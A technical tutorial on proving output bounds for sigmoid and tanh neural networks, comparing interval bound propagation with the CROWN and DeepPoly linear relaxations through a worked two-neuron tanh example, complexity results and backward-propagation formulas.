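# Verifying sigmoid and tanh networks with CROWN, DeepPoly and linear programming

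## The verification problem and the example network

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and tests check only some of them. The conditions are usually modest. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) notes that nobody can formally define which pictures show a dog, but anyone can state precisely that a small change to a picture must not change its label. Other conditions concern controllers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and proved, among other properties, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

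CROWN and DeepPoly are closely related verification methods. They compute guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs by replacing the curved functions inside the network with straight lines.

### Networks, regions and specifications

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. A layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function σ to every entry of the result. For each neuron, y is the pre-activation, meaning the weighted sum plus bias, and z = σ(y) is the neuron's output. The last layer usually has no activation function, so the network's outputs are weighted sums of the last z values plus biases. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CROWN, uses this set-up.

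The two activation functions of interest here are

sigmoid(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y)), with values between 0 and 1, and

tanh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y)) / (e^y + e^(−y)), with values between −1 and 1.

Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(y) = 2·sigmoid(2y) − 1. Both functions increase everywhere, and both are convex (they bend upward) below 0 and concave (they bend downward) above it. We call any activation function of this form "S-shaped". The usual comparison is with ReLU, max(0, y), which consists of two straight pieces.

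One small tanh network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each free to take any value in [−1, 1], and two neurons:

y1 = x1 + x2, z1 = tanh(y1)

y2 = x1 − x2, z2 = tanh(y2)

The task is to find upper bounds on two outputs, f = z1 + z2 and g = 2·z1.

The input region in this example is a box, where each input has its own lower and upper limit. In robustness questions, the region is more often a ball containing all inputs x within some distance ε of a data point x0. The distance is an ℓp norm, where p = 1 gives the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates, p = 2 gives Euclidean distance, and p = ∞ gives the largest absolute change to any coordinate. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) point out in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. The example's region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin.

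A specification is an inequality on the network's outputs that is to be proved for every input in the region. For a classifier, it typically concerns a margin, the difference between two class scores. The network produces one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so it assigns label A throughout the region if s_A − s_B is positive for every other class B. With ten classes, this gives nine linear inequalities. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), uses a two-class running example in which a small network's first score should exceed its second for all inputs in [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

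Bounding the margin as a single expression can give a tighter bound than bounding each score separately. Suppose one score is z1 + 0.1 and its rival is z1. The margin is 0.1 for every input, so the specification holds. But z1 ranges from −0.964 to 0.964 in the example network, so bounding the two scores separately and then subtracting shows only that the margin is at least −0.864 − 0.964 = −1.828. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) avoid this problem by appending the margin, a linear combination of the scores, to the network as an extra layer without an activation function. Because this layer is linear, it needs no approximation of its own.

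After that step, every specification of this kind has the form F(x) > 0 for all x in a box, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) state in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. For instance, the claim "f stays below 1.6" becomes 1.6 − f > 0, and an upper bound on f below 1.6 proves it.

### The true maxima, and what plain intervals give

The example is small enough to solve by hand, so there is a right answer against which to measure every later bound.

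The maximum of g is 2·tanh(2) = 1.928, because tanh is increasing and the largest possible y1 is 2, at the input (1, 1).

The maximum of f is 2·tanh(1) ≈ 1.523, attained at the input (1, 0). The pre-activations satisfy y1 + y2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2. If both are at least 0, they lie where tanh is concave, so for a fixed sum, tanh(y1) + tanh(y2) is largest when y1 = y2 = x1. Hence f ≤ 2·tanh(x1) ≤ 2·tanh(1). If one pre-activation is negative, its tanh is negative and the other tanh is less than 1, so f is below 1.

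Nobody can do this by hand for a network with thousands of neurons. The simplest automatic method is interval bound propagation, which computes a range of values for each neuron, layer by layer. To find the upper end of a weighted sum's range, it uses the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For the lower end, it does the reverse. For an increasing activation function such as tanh, it only has to apply the function to both ends of the range.

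In the example network, the largest value of y1 = x1 + x2 is 1 + 1 = 2, and the largest value of y2 = x1 − x2 is 1 − (−1) = 2. The smallest value of both is −2. These are pre-activation bounds, meaning numbers l and u with l ≤ y ≤ u for every allowed input. Since 0 lies strictly between −2 and 2, the range of each neuron includes some of the convex part of the curve and some of the concave part. Later sections call such neurons crossing neurons. With each y in [−2, 2], the range of each z is [−0.964, 0.964], and adding the two upper ends gives f ≤ 1.928.

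That is about a quarter above the true maximum of 1.523. Every range before the final addition was exact, so the whole error comes from that step. y1 = 2 occurs only at the input (1, 1) and y2 = 2 only at (1, −1), so no single input produces both. Interval bound propagation treats the ranges of y1 and y2 separately and ignores that both depend on x1 and x2, so it allows y1 + y2 = 4 although the true limit is 2. This error does not arise for g, which involves only one neuron, and interval bound propagation returns the exact value of 1.928.

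In a deep network, nearly every neuron combines many earlier ones, so this loss recurs layer after layer. LeCates and Wu describe interval bounds as quick to compute but typically loose.

### Sound and complete

In the example, interval bound propagation gives an upper bound of 1.928 on f, which proves the claim f < 1.95. This bound is too high to prove f < 1.6, which is true. It also cannot settle f < 1.5, which is false, with (1, 0) as a counterexample. The method returns "unknown" for both claims, so the user cannot tell from that result whether a claim is true or false.

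A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete.

Definitions of soundness and completeness vary somewhat between papers. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) also require that a sound algorithm never report a counterexample that does not exist, and they call an algorithm complete if it always terminates. Meng and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never rejects a safe network. The trade-off is the same under any of these definitions. Meng and colleagues observe that soundness, completeness and a reasonable running time are hard to achieve together, and that the verifiers of the years before their survey mostly gave up completeness. A verifier cannot give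 up soundness, because a "proof" that might be wrong is no better than a test.

### Why exact answers are expensive

An exact method does exist for ReLU networks, at least in theory. A ReLU neuron is either active (y > 0, and the output is y) or inactive (y ≤ 0, and the output is 0). Once every neuron's state is fixed, the whole network is linear, and a linear program, which maximises or minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, can settle that case. But n ReLU neurons give up to 2^n cases, so the four neurons in the illustration by Meng and colleagues give up to 16, and the 300 in each of the collision-avoidance networks give up to 2^300. Katz and colleagues found that, in practice, many neurons never need to be split into their two states, which shrinks the search considerably. Even so, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that the Reluplex solver could take several hours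 to answer one question about a network of that size.

Deciding whether some input in the region produces a forbidden output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A fast method for all instances is therefore unlikely to exist, since it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that have resisted one for decades. Katz and colleagues claimed NP-completeness in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). One gap was that Katz and colleagues proposed guessing the offending input as evidence for a "yes" without showing that a short description of that input exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each neuron is active or inactive and solve the rest with a linear program.

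The hardness half of the proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3SAT, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses with three terms each. Small groups of neurons imitate "not" and "or", and an output counts the satisfied clauses. What remains is to force real-valued inputs to be exactly 0 or 1. For this Sälzer and Lange build the expression

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

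out of two ReLUs. It equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so a specification that demands 0 there leaves only true-or-false inputs. A verifier that can decide whether some input reaches the full clause count has solved the puzzle.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output, and Bournez and colleagues show the same for networks only four neurons wide. But with a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, extends the guess-the-piece argument to every piecewise-linear activation function.

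Sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces. For example, the slope of tanh at y is 1 − tanh²(y), which changes with y. No finite list of linear cases can therefore describe the network exactly. Many short line segments can approximate the curve, but a proof has to account for the error in each one.

It is not even clear whether an exact method exists. In the 1950s Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Such an algorithm exists for statements without the exponential, but the full question is still open. Isac and colleagues prove that verification is decidable for networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes. Their theorem covers that whole set of functions, so it does not rule out that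 networks with tanh alone are easier. In 2023 they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to terminate with a correct answer on networks with smooth activations.

In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) show that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For networks with one hidden layer, they don't need the conjecture, but they require certain exponentials of the biases and of the rescaled input limits to be rational. They expect similar results for tanh. The example network has only one hidden layer but would fail this condition, because its input limits are ±1 and e is irrational.

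Bournez and colleagues study a version of the problem with a small tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and one of these two cases is promised to hold. For tanh and sigmoid, this version is NP-complete even at a width of six neurons. With the tolerance, an algorithm is therefore known to exist, and the worst-case complexity is of the same kind as for ReLU. Because of this complexity, practical verifiers rely on sound bounds that may leave the question undecided, and they try faster bounds before slower ones.

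### The origin of CROWN and DeepPoly

Both methods grew out of work published in 2018, on two sides of computer science. In machine learning, Weng and colleagues had introduced Fast-Lin, which encloses each ReLU between two lines of equal slope. CROWN, presented at the NeurIPS conference at the end of that year, allows the two slopes to differ and so extends to sigmoid, tanh and other curves. On ReLU networks Zhang and colleagues reported certified robustness radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and for a network of more than 10,000 neurons their program needed about a minute on one processor core. (By 2026 Li and colleagues could describe a descendant of CROWN that handles tens of thousands of sub-regions at once on a graphics processor.)

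DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, appeared at the programming-languages conference POPL in January 2019. It comes from program analysis, where researchers had long tracked a set guaranteed to contain every value a program's variables can take. Its 2018 predecessors represented this set with zonotopes, symmetric many-sided shapes that keep some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. One of these predecessors, DeepZ, already covered sigmoid and tanh. The communities behind CROWN and DeepPoly still use different terms, but LeCates and Wu treat the two methods as the same analysis.

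## Bounding a sigmoid or tanh neuron with two lines

CROWN and DeepPoly repeat one step at every neuron. The verifier already has pre-activation bounds l and u, and it looks for a line that stays on or above the activation curve between l and u, and another that stays on or below it. Zhang and colleagues write the condition as

h_L(y) ≤ σ(y) ≤ h_U(y) for every y in [l, u],

where h_L is the lower line and h_U the upper one. The pair is a linear relaxation of the neuron. It replaces the exact equation z = σ(y) with two inequalities. Every pair (y, z) that the neuron can produce satisfies both inequalities, but so do many pairs that it cannot produce, and that is where the method loses precision.

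The lines only have to bound the curve on [l, u]. They may cross it outside that range, because y never takes those values. Narrow ranges allow much tighter bounds, since a smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch. Between 0.9 and 1.1, tanh fits between two parallel lines 0.0032 apart. On the example network's range of [−2, 2], the two lines that CROWN uses are 0.398 apart.

Several lines on each side would fit the curve better, but the number of combinations grows too fast. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DeepPoly, shows that if every neuron has two lower lines, a weighted sum with p positive coefficients has 2^p possible lower lines after a single substitution. Using one line on each side keeps this number at one. Zhang and colleagues also worked out a version of CROWN that uses parabolas instead of lines,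 but maximising the resulting expression over the input region is in general a non-convex problem, and they had to restrict which way the parabolas bend to avoid that.

### CROWN's rule

Sigmoid and tanh change from convex to concave at 0, so the choice of lines depends on where 0 lies relative to l and u.

If l ≥ 0, σ is concave on the whole range [l, u]. A concave curve lies above the chord between any two of its points and below each of its tangents. CROWN's lower line is the chord through the end points (l, σ(l)) and (u, σ(u)), which has slope (σ(u) − σ(l)) / (u − l). The upper line is the tangent at any point d between l and u. For tanh on [0.5, 2], the chord is 0.3346y + 0.2948, and the tangent at the midpoint d = 1.25 is 0.2804y + 0.4978. The best choice of d depends on the property to be proved.

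If u ≤ 0, the range lies in the convex part, so the chord is the upper line and a tangent at any d between l and u is the lower line.

A crossing neuron, with l < 0 < u, is harder to bound. For tanh on [−2, 2], the chord 0.482y is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since it is below the curve at y = 1 (0.482 against 0.762) and, by symmetry, above it at y = −1. A tangent can also fail as an upper bound. The tangent at 0.5 drops to −1.504 at y = −2, where the curve is at −0.964. Tangents far enough to the right are flat enough to stay above the curve at the left end. CROWN uses the steepest of these as the upper line, which passes through the left end point (l, σ(l)) and touches the curve at some d ≥ 0.

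This line lies above the curve on the whole range. To the right of 0, the curve is concave, so it stays below its tangent at d. To the left of 0, the curve is convex, so it stays below the chord from (l, σ(l)) to (0, σ(0)). The upper line meets that chord at l and is higher than it at 0, so it lies above both the chord and the curve there.

The lower line for a crossing neuron passes through the right end point (u, σ(u)) and is tangent to the curve at some d ≤ 0.

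Implementations of the CROWN paper's rule should follow its tables, which agree with this geometry, rather than its running text, which contains two errors. The text describes the function as concave in the convex case and, for crossing neurons, refers to the upper line twice when the second reference should be to the lower line.

### The search for the tangent point

For the upper line of a crossing neuron, the tangent point d solves

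(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d), with d ≥ 0.

The left side is the slope of the line from the left end point to the curve at d, and the right side is the slope of the curve at d. Because d appears both inside and outside the exponential function, no elementary formula gives its value, so Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search.

A binary search needs a way to decide whether a trial value is too small or too large. At d = 0 the curve is steeper than the connecting line, because it bends upward all the way from l to 0. For large d the curve is almost flat while the connecting line still rises, so somewhere in between the two slopes agree. They agree only once. Multiplying the difference of the slopes by d − l gives

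σ(d) − σ(l) − (d − l)·σ′(d),

whose derivative is −(d − l)·σ″(d). That is positive for every d > 0, because σ″ is negative there. The difference therefore only increases, and its sign shows on which side of the tangent point a trial value lies.

For the example neuron, tanh on [−2, 2], the search starts with the interval from 0 to 2:

- At d = 1 the connecting line has slope 0.575 and the curve 0.420. The curve is already flatter, so d is too large.
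- At d = 0.5 the slopes are 0.570 and 0.786, so d is too small.
- At d = 0.75 they are 0.582 and 0.597, so d is still slightly too small.
- At d = 0.875 they are 0.580 and 0.505, so d is too large again.

Eleven halvings locate the tangent point to within 0.001. It is d = 0.770, and the upper line is

0.5816y + 0.1991.

Because tanh is symmetric about the origin, the lower line is 0.5816y − 0.1991, touching at −0.770. (Rounding matters even here. With four decimals the upper line has height −0.9641 at y = −2, a hair below the true −0.96403, so a verifier has to control the rounding before it can call such a line sound.)

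The same search works for sigmoid, because the identity sigmoid(y) = (tanh(y/2) + 1) / 2 turns tangents to tanh into tangents to sigmoid. On [−4, 4], the upper line for sigmoid is 0.1454y + 0.5996, which touches the curve at y = 1.540.

When the solution d lies beyond the right end of the range, Zhang and colleagues use the chord as the upper line. This can happen because the equation for d contains l but not u, so tanh with l = −2 always gives d = 0.770, even if u is only 0.5. The chord is valid here, although it was not on [−2, 2]. The curve is steeper than the chord at u, so it lies below the chord just to the left of u, and its convex part cannot rise back above the chord. On [−2, 0.5] the chord is 0.5705y + 0.1769. The tangent line with d = 0.770 would also be sound on this range, but at y = 0.5 its height is 0.490, while the chord's is 0.462, the exact value of tanh. For the lower line,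 they use the chord when the solution d is at or below l.

Zhang and colleagues write each line in CROWN as α(y + β), where α is the slope, so the tangent at d has β = σ(d)/α − d. Where the curve is nearly flat, α is close to 0 and β becomes huge. The tangent to tanh at 5, for instance, has a slope of about 0.00018 and a β of about 5,500. In such cases, they recommend computing the product α·β directly as σ(d) − α·d, which is the line's height at y = 0.

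### DeepPoly's rule

DeepPoly does without the search. Its rule needs two slopes, which Singh and colleagues call λ and λ′:

λ = (σ(u) − σ(l)) / (u − l), the slope of the chord, and

λ′ = min(σ′(l), σ′(u)), the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two ends.

The lower line passes through the left end point, with slope λ if l > 0 and λ′ otherwise. The upper line passes through the right end point, with slope λ if u ≤ 0 and λ′ otherwise. If l = u, both lines are the constant σ(l).

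When the slope is λ, the line is the chord, and the argument is the same as for CROWN. When the slope is λ′, the line is a valid bound because λ′ is the smallest slope of the curve anywhere between l and u. This is because an S-shaped function gets steeper up to 0 and flatter afterwards, so on any range it is least steep at one of the two ends. The upper line meets the curve at the right end point. Moving left from there, the curve falls at least as fast as the line, so it never gets above it. Similarly, the lower line meets the curve at the left end point, and the curve rises at least as fast as the line to the right, so it never gets below it.

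The computation requires little more than the function's values at l and u, because the slopes follow from those values: tanh′ = 1 − tanh² and sigmoid′ = sigmoid·(1 − sigmoid).

This rule is a special case of CROWN's except on ranges that cross 0. In the concave part, the slope is smaller at u than at l, so DeepPoly's upper line is the tangent at u, which is one of the tangents CROWN allows. In the convex part, the slope is smaller at l, so its lower line is the tangent at l.

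There DeepPoly's lines are parallel, and they coincide with those of DeepZ, the zonotope method that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, which uses two parallel lines of slope λ′ through the end points on every range. The DeepZ paper also gives the reason for this particular slope. A parallelogram between two lines of slope s through the end points has area

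(σ(u) − σ(l) − s·(u − l))·(u − l),

which shrinks as s grows, and λ′ is the largest slope for which both lines are guaranteed to stay on their own side of the curve. The slope is therefore the best available among parallel lines through the end points. CROWN's lines for a crossing neuron are outside that family, since its upper line passes through the left end point instead of the right one.

DeepPoly's upper line also equals σ(u) at the right end and its lower line equals σ(l) at the left, so the relaxation never allows an output outside [σ(l), σ(u)], the range that plain intervals would give. This is an advantage over CROWN's rule, which can allow outputs outside that range. Singh and colleagues require every rule in DeepPoly to stay within the interval range because their later computations rely on it.

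### The two upper lines on the example neuron

For tanh on [−2, 2] both end slopes are 1 − tanh²(2) = 0.0707, so DeepPoly's upper line is

0.0707y + 0.8227.

Its height can be compared with that of CROWN's line, 0.5816y + 0.1991, at three points:

| y | tanh(y) | CROWN's upper line | DeepPoly's upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.964 | −0.964 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.781 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.362 | 0.964 |

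CROWN's line is exact at the left end and close to the curve at y = 1, but at y = 2 it allows an output of 1.362, which no tanh neuron can produce. DeepPoly's line is exact at y = 2 but very loose at the left end. The two lines cross at y = 1.22. CROWN's is the tighter upper bound to the left of that point, and DeepPoly's is tighter to the right.

This happens whenever CROWN's tangent point lies inside the range, because each line then meets the curve at an endpoint where the other does not. When CROWN uses the chord instead, its upper line is at least as tight as DeepPoly's throughout the range. On [−2, 0.5], for example, DeepPoly's upper line is 0.0707y + 0.4268, which meets the chord at y = 0.5 and lies above it everywhere else in the range.

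In their survey, Meng and colleagues describe CROWN's rule as more precise than DeepPoly's for ranges that span 0. They point out that DeepPoly's slope tends to 0 when an end of the range lies in the flat part of the curve. On [−4, 4], DeepPoly's slope λ′ is 0.0013, so its lines are almost horizontal and the relaxation is hardly better than a plain interval, while CROWN's upper line still has a slope of 0.353. CROWN's upper line is also tighter on [−2, 2], where its average height is 0.199, compared with 0.823 for DeepPoly's.

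This conclusion does not hold for every crossing neuron. For tanh on [−0.1, 3], CROWN's upper line has to pass through the curve's left end point and touches the curve again at about 0.05, where tanh is nearly at its steepest. The line therefore has a slope of 0.9975 and reaches 2.99 at y = 3, about three times tanh's upper limit of 1. Its average height is 1.45, against 0.98 for DeepPoly's line. If l were 0, CROWN could use a tangent further right, such as the one at 1.5, which reaches only 1.18 at y = 3. That tangent is also valid on [−0.1, 3], but CROWN's original rule does not consider it.

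So CROWN's rule does well on ranges that extend far to both sides of 0 and badly on lopsided ranges that barely cross 0. The experiments in the DeepPoly paper don't show how often each case occurs in trained networks, because Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with Fast-Lin, DeepZ and an older zonotope analyser called AI², but not with CROWN.

Meng and colleagues also mention, as a point in DeepPoly's favour, that it avoids the time spent on the tangent search, although they add that a binary search takes only logarithmic time. The saving is small in practice, because the search needs about a dozen evaluations of tanh for each line, while carrying one neuron's bounds back through the network takes on the order of a million multiplications when each layer has 1,024 neurons. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues said that curved activations take about 20% longer than ReLU. Their timings show increases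 of 16% to 40%, with the higher figures on the smaller network, but the ReLU and tanh networks were trained separately, so the search may not account for all of the difference.

### In what sense CROWN and DeepPoly are equivalent

The equivalence that LeCates and Wu and many others assume needs a qualification for sigmoid and tanh networks.

CROWN and DeepPoly carry lines through the network in the same way. Both start from an output expression and replace each neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs remain. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) describe DeepPoly this way in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, and the central theorem of the CROWN paper contains the same sign test. Given the same lines, the two methods produce the same bounds, apart from rounding.

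For ReLU, the two methods also use the same lines, except in one case. When l < 0 < u, both use the chord as the upper line and either y or 0 as the lower line, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. If u = −l, the areas are equal, and the CROWN paper picks y while the DeepPoly paper picks 0. Much of the literature concerns ReLU networks, so calling the methods equivalent rarely causes problems.

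CROWN's and DeepPoly's original rules give different lines for a crossing tanh or sigmoid neuron. In the example, CROWN's lines lead to the smaller bound on f = z1 + z2, and DeepPoly's lead to the smaller bound on g = 2·z1. Both sets of lines are sound, but a verifier may prove a claim about a network with one set and return "unknown" with the other.

Either rule works outside its original method because the backward procedure accepts any valid pair of lines. Zhang and colleagues state that their bounds hold for any such lines a user can supply. Singh, Sarita and colleagues present a programming language for verifiers that defines the rule for each operation separately from the order in which the analysis visits the neurons, so their tool can check the soundness of each rule on its own. Both rules also appear in other work. Meng and colleagues list a 2020 verifier, VeriNet, among the users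 of CROWN's tangent construction, and *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the soundness proof for DeepPoly's smaller-end-slope rule. A result labelled "CROWN" or "DeepPoly" on a tanh network is therefore hard to reproduce unless the researchers also state which lines they used.

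## Propagating the lines backward and forward through the network

Each relaxation line bounds only one neuron, so to prove a specification, a verifier has to chain the lines of all the neurons until only the output and the inputs are left. CROWN and DeepPoly do this by backward propagation, which starts from the output expression and works back to the inputs. Forward propagation starts from the inputs and takes less computation when there are few of them, but it usually gives looser bounds.

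### The backward pass

Take the upper bound on f = z1 + z2 with CROWN's lines. Both coefficients are positive, so replacing each z with its upper line can only make the expression larger:

f ≤ (0.5816·y1 + 0.1991) + (0.5816·y2 + 0.1991).

Substituting y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2 loses nothing, because these are equations. The x2 terms cancel, leaving

f ≤ 1.1632·x1 + 0.3982.

Since x1 is at most 1, f is at most 1.561. That proves the claim f < 1.6, which interval bound propagation could not prove with its bound of 1.928. The true maximum is 1.523.

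This bound is tighter than the interval bound because the x2 terms cancel. Propagating DeepPoly's lines the same way gives f ≤ 0.1413·x1 + 1.6455, so f ≤ 1.787. The x2 terms cancel here too, but the lines are so flat that the cancellation lowers the bound only slightly.

When a variable has a negative coefficient, an upper bound on the expression uses that variable's lower line, and a lower bound uses its upper line. For example, z1 − z2 increases as z2 decreases, so its upper bound uses the upper line for z1 and the lower line for z2.

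For a network with any number of layers, write each neuron's upper line as α_U·y + γ_U and its lower line as α_L·y + γ_L. The procedure for an upper bound is then:

1. Start with the specification's coefficients on the outputs, written as a row Λ, and a running constant of 0.
2. Multiply Λ by the layer's weight matrix W. The result, A, holds the coefficients on the previous layer's z values. Add Λ·b to the constant.
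3. Check the sign of each entry of A. If A_i is at least 0, replace z_i with its upper line, so that the new coefficient is A_i·α_U and the constant grows by A_i·γ_U. If A_i is negative, do the same with the lower line.
4. The new coefficients apply to the pre-activations one layer further down. Repeat from step 2 with that layer's W and b, and stop when step 2 produces coefficients on the inputs.

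Step 2 is exact, and step 3 never decreases the expression for any allowed input, so the final linear function lies on or above the output throughout the region. Swapping the two lines in step 3 gives a lower bound instead.

Zhang and colleagues condense the procedure into a recursion. Let Λₖ be the row of coefficients on the pre-activations of layer k, in a network with m layers. Then Λₘ is the specification's row, and

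Λₖ₋₁ = (Λₖ Wₖ) ⊙ λₖ₋₁ for k = m, m − 1, …, 1.

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The row λₖ₋₁ contains, for each neuron, the slope of the line that the sign test selects, and λ₀ is all ones because the inputs have no activation function. The upper bound is

output ≤ Λ₀ x + Λ₁(b₁ + Δ₁) + … + Λₘ(bₘ + Δₘ).

Here Δₖ contains the offsets β of the selected lines, which are written in CROWN's form α(y + β), and Δₘ is 0. For f in the example, Λ₂ = 1, Λ₁ = (0.5816, 0.5816) and Λ₀ = (1.1632, 0). Each β is 0.342, and the constant is again 2 × 0.5816 × 0.342 = 0.398.

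### Concretisation

The backward pass ends with a linear function of the inputs. Concretisation turns this function into a number by finding its maximum over the input region for an upper bound, or its minimum for a lower bound. Over a box, the maximum occurs where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit.

For a ball of radius ε around x0 in an ℓp norm, the maximum is

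ε·‖Λ₀‖_q + Λ₀ x0 + constant, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The last two terms are the function's value at the centre, and the first is the most that a perturbation can add. In an ℓ∞ ball, every coordinate can move by ε in the direction that increases the function, so the gain is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients (q = 1). An ℓ1 ball limits the total movement to ε, so the largest gain is ε times the largest absolute coefficient, reached by moving only that coordinate (q = ∞). In a Euclidean ball, the best move is along Λ₀, and the gain is ε times its length (q = 2).

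The same linear function can therefore give different bounds for different input regions. For g = 2·z1, CROWN's lines give the upper bound 1.1632·x1 + 1.1632·x2 + 0.3982, whose maximum over the example's box is 2.725. The lines are also valid over the disc of radius 1 around the origin, because the disc lies inside the box, and the maximum there is 1.645 + 0.398 = 2.043.

The input region can also be a set of sentences instead of a ball or a box. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) let an attacker replace up to δ words in a sentence with listed synonyms. The linear bound is then a constant plus one term per word. To minimise it, they go through the sentence word by word and record the smallest total so far for each number of replacements used. At each word, they either keep the original or use one replacement on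 the synonym with the smallest term. This finds the exact minimum without listing every possible sentence.

### Linear bounds that are worse than intervals

The bound of 2.725 on g is well above the true maximum of 1.928, which plain intervals find exactly. The error comes from CROWN's upper line, which allows 1.362 at y = 2, where tanh is 0.964. g reaches its maximum there, and there is no second neuron whose inputs could cancel anything. DeepPoly's upper line meets the curve at y = 2, so it also gives the exact maximum.

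| Output | True maximum | Intervals | Backward, CROWN's lines | Backward, DeepPoly's lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = z1 + z2 | 1.523 | 1.928 | 1.561 | 1.787 |
| g = 2·z1 | 1.928 | 1.928 | 2.725 | 1.928 |

All of these bounds are sound, so the smallest is too. Interval bounds take almost no computation compared with a backward pass, so a tool should compute both and keep the better bound for each hidden neuron and output.

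The same problem occurs in trained networks, where it is sometimes large. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used several methods to verify convolutional networks that had been trained to have good interval bounds. They measured the verified error, the share of test images for which a method fails to prove that the label is correct throughout the ball. On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the verified error at ε = 0.3 was 10.68% with intervals and 65.26% with CROWN. At ε = 0.1 the difference was much smaller, with 5.83% for intervals and 7.05% for CROWN.

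These were ReLU networks, where the cause is similar. When CROWN picks y as a neuron's lower line, the relaxation allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. Xu and colleagues note that using the constant 0 instead makes the relaxation provably tighter than intervals.

The test suite for Luna, the 2026 bound propagator by LeCates and Wu, includes a check that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds on every test instance. This check can catch programming errors, but a correct implementation of CROWN's rule can fail it, as g shows. A tool is sure to pass only if it keeps the tighter of the two bounds.

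### Bounds for the hidden layers

Every line in the backward pass depends on the pre-activation bounds l and u of its neuron. In the example, these came directly from the inputs, which gives exact bounds for a first layer over a box. For deeper layers, the verifier must compute bounds before it can draw any lines.

CROWN finds these bounds with more backward passes. It treats each neuron of the second layer as the output and runs a backward pass to the inputs once for u and once for l. The second layer now has lines, so CROWN can do the same for the third layer, and so on up the network. It runs the pass for the specification last.

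These hidden-layer passes account for most of the computation. Suppose the network has m layers of n neurons. Bounding a whole layer means carrying n rows of coefficients at once, so each step down multiplies two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. Layer k needs about k such steps, so all m layers together need 1 + 2 + … + m, or roughly m²/2, and CROWN's total is O(m²n³). An ordinary evaluation of the network takes only about m·n² multiplications, so CROWN requires as much computation as on the order of m·n evaluations.

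The final pass takes far less computation because it carries only one row per output expression. With 1,024 neurons per layer and ten class scores, one step of the final pass takes about 10 million multiplications, compared with about 1.07 billion for one step of a hidden-layer pass.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore use a shortcut called CROWN-IBP, which computes all the hidden-layer bounds by interval bound propagation (IBP) and runs only the final backward pass. With n_L outputs, this reduces the number of operations from O(mn²(mn + n_L)) to O(mn²·n_L). In convolutional networks, it also avoids combining pairs of large convolutions in the hidden-layer passes, for which graphics processors have no efficient operation. The final pass has only a few rows, which graphics processors can efficiently push through each layer with a transposed convolution.

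Using interval ranges makes the lines looser. Suppose the example network had another layer containing a neuron z3 = tanh(f). Intervals put f between −1.928 and 1.928, and a backward pass with CROWN's lines puts it between −1.561 and 1.561. CROWN's two lines for z3 are 0.378 apart on the wider range and 0.269 apart on the narrower one. In a deep network the lines get looser with each layer, because the interval ranges widen relative to the true ranges.

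With CROWN's rule, however, a narrower range can make the final bound worse. The upper bound on z3 is 1.185 with the narrower range and 1.118 with the wider one, because the narrower range gives a steeper line and the maximum is at the right end, where a steep line overshoots the curve most. (Neither bound is useful here, since applying tanh to f's upper bound gives 0.916.) DeepPoly's lines don't have this problem, because they can only move closer to the curve when the range shrinks.

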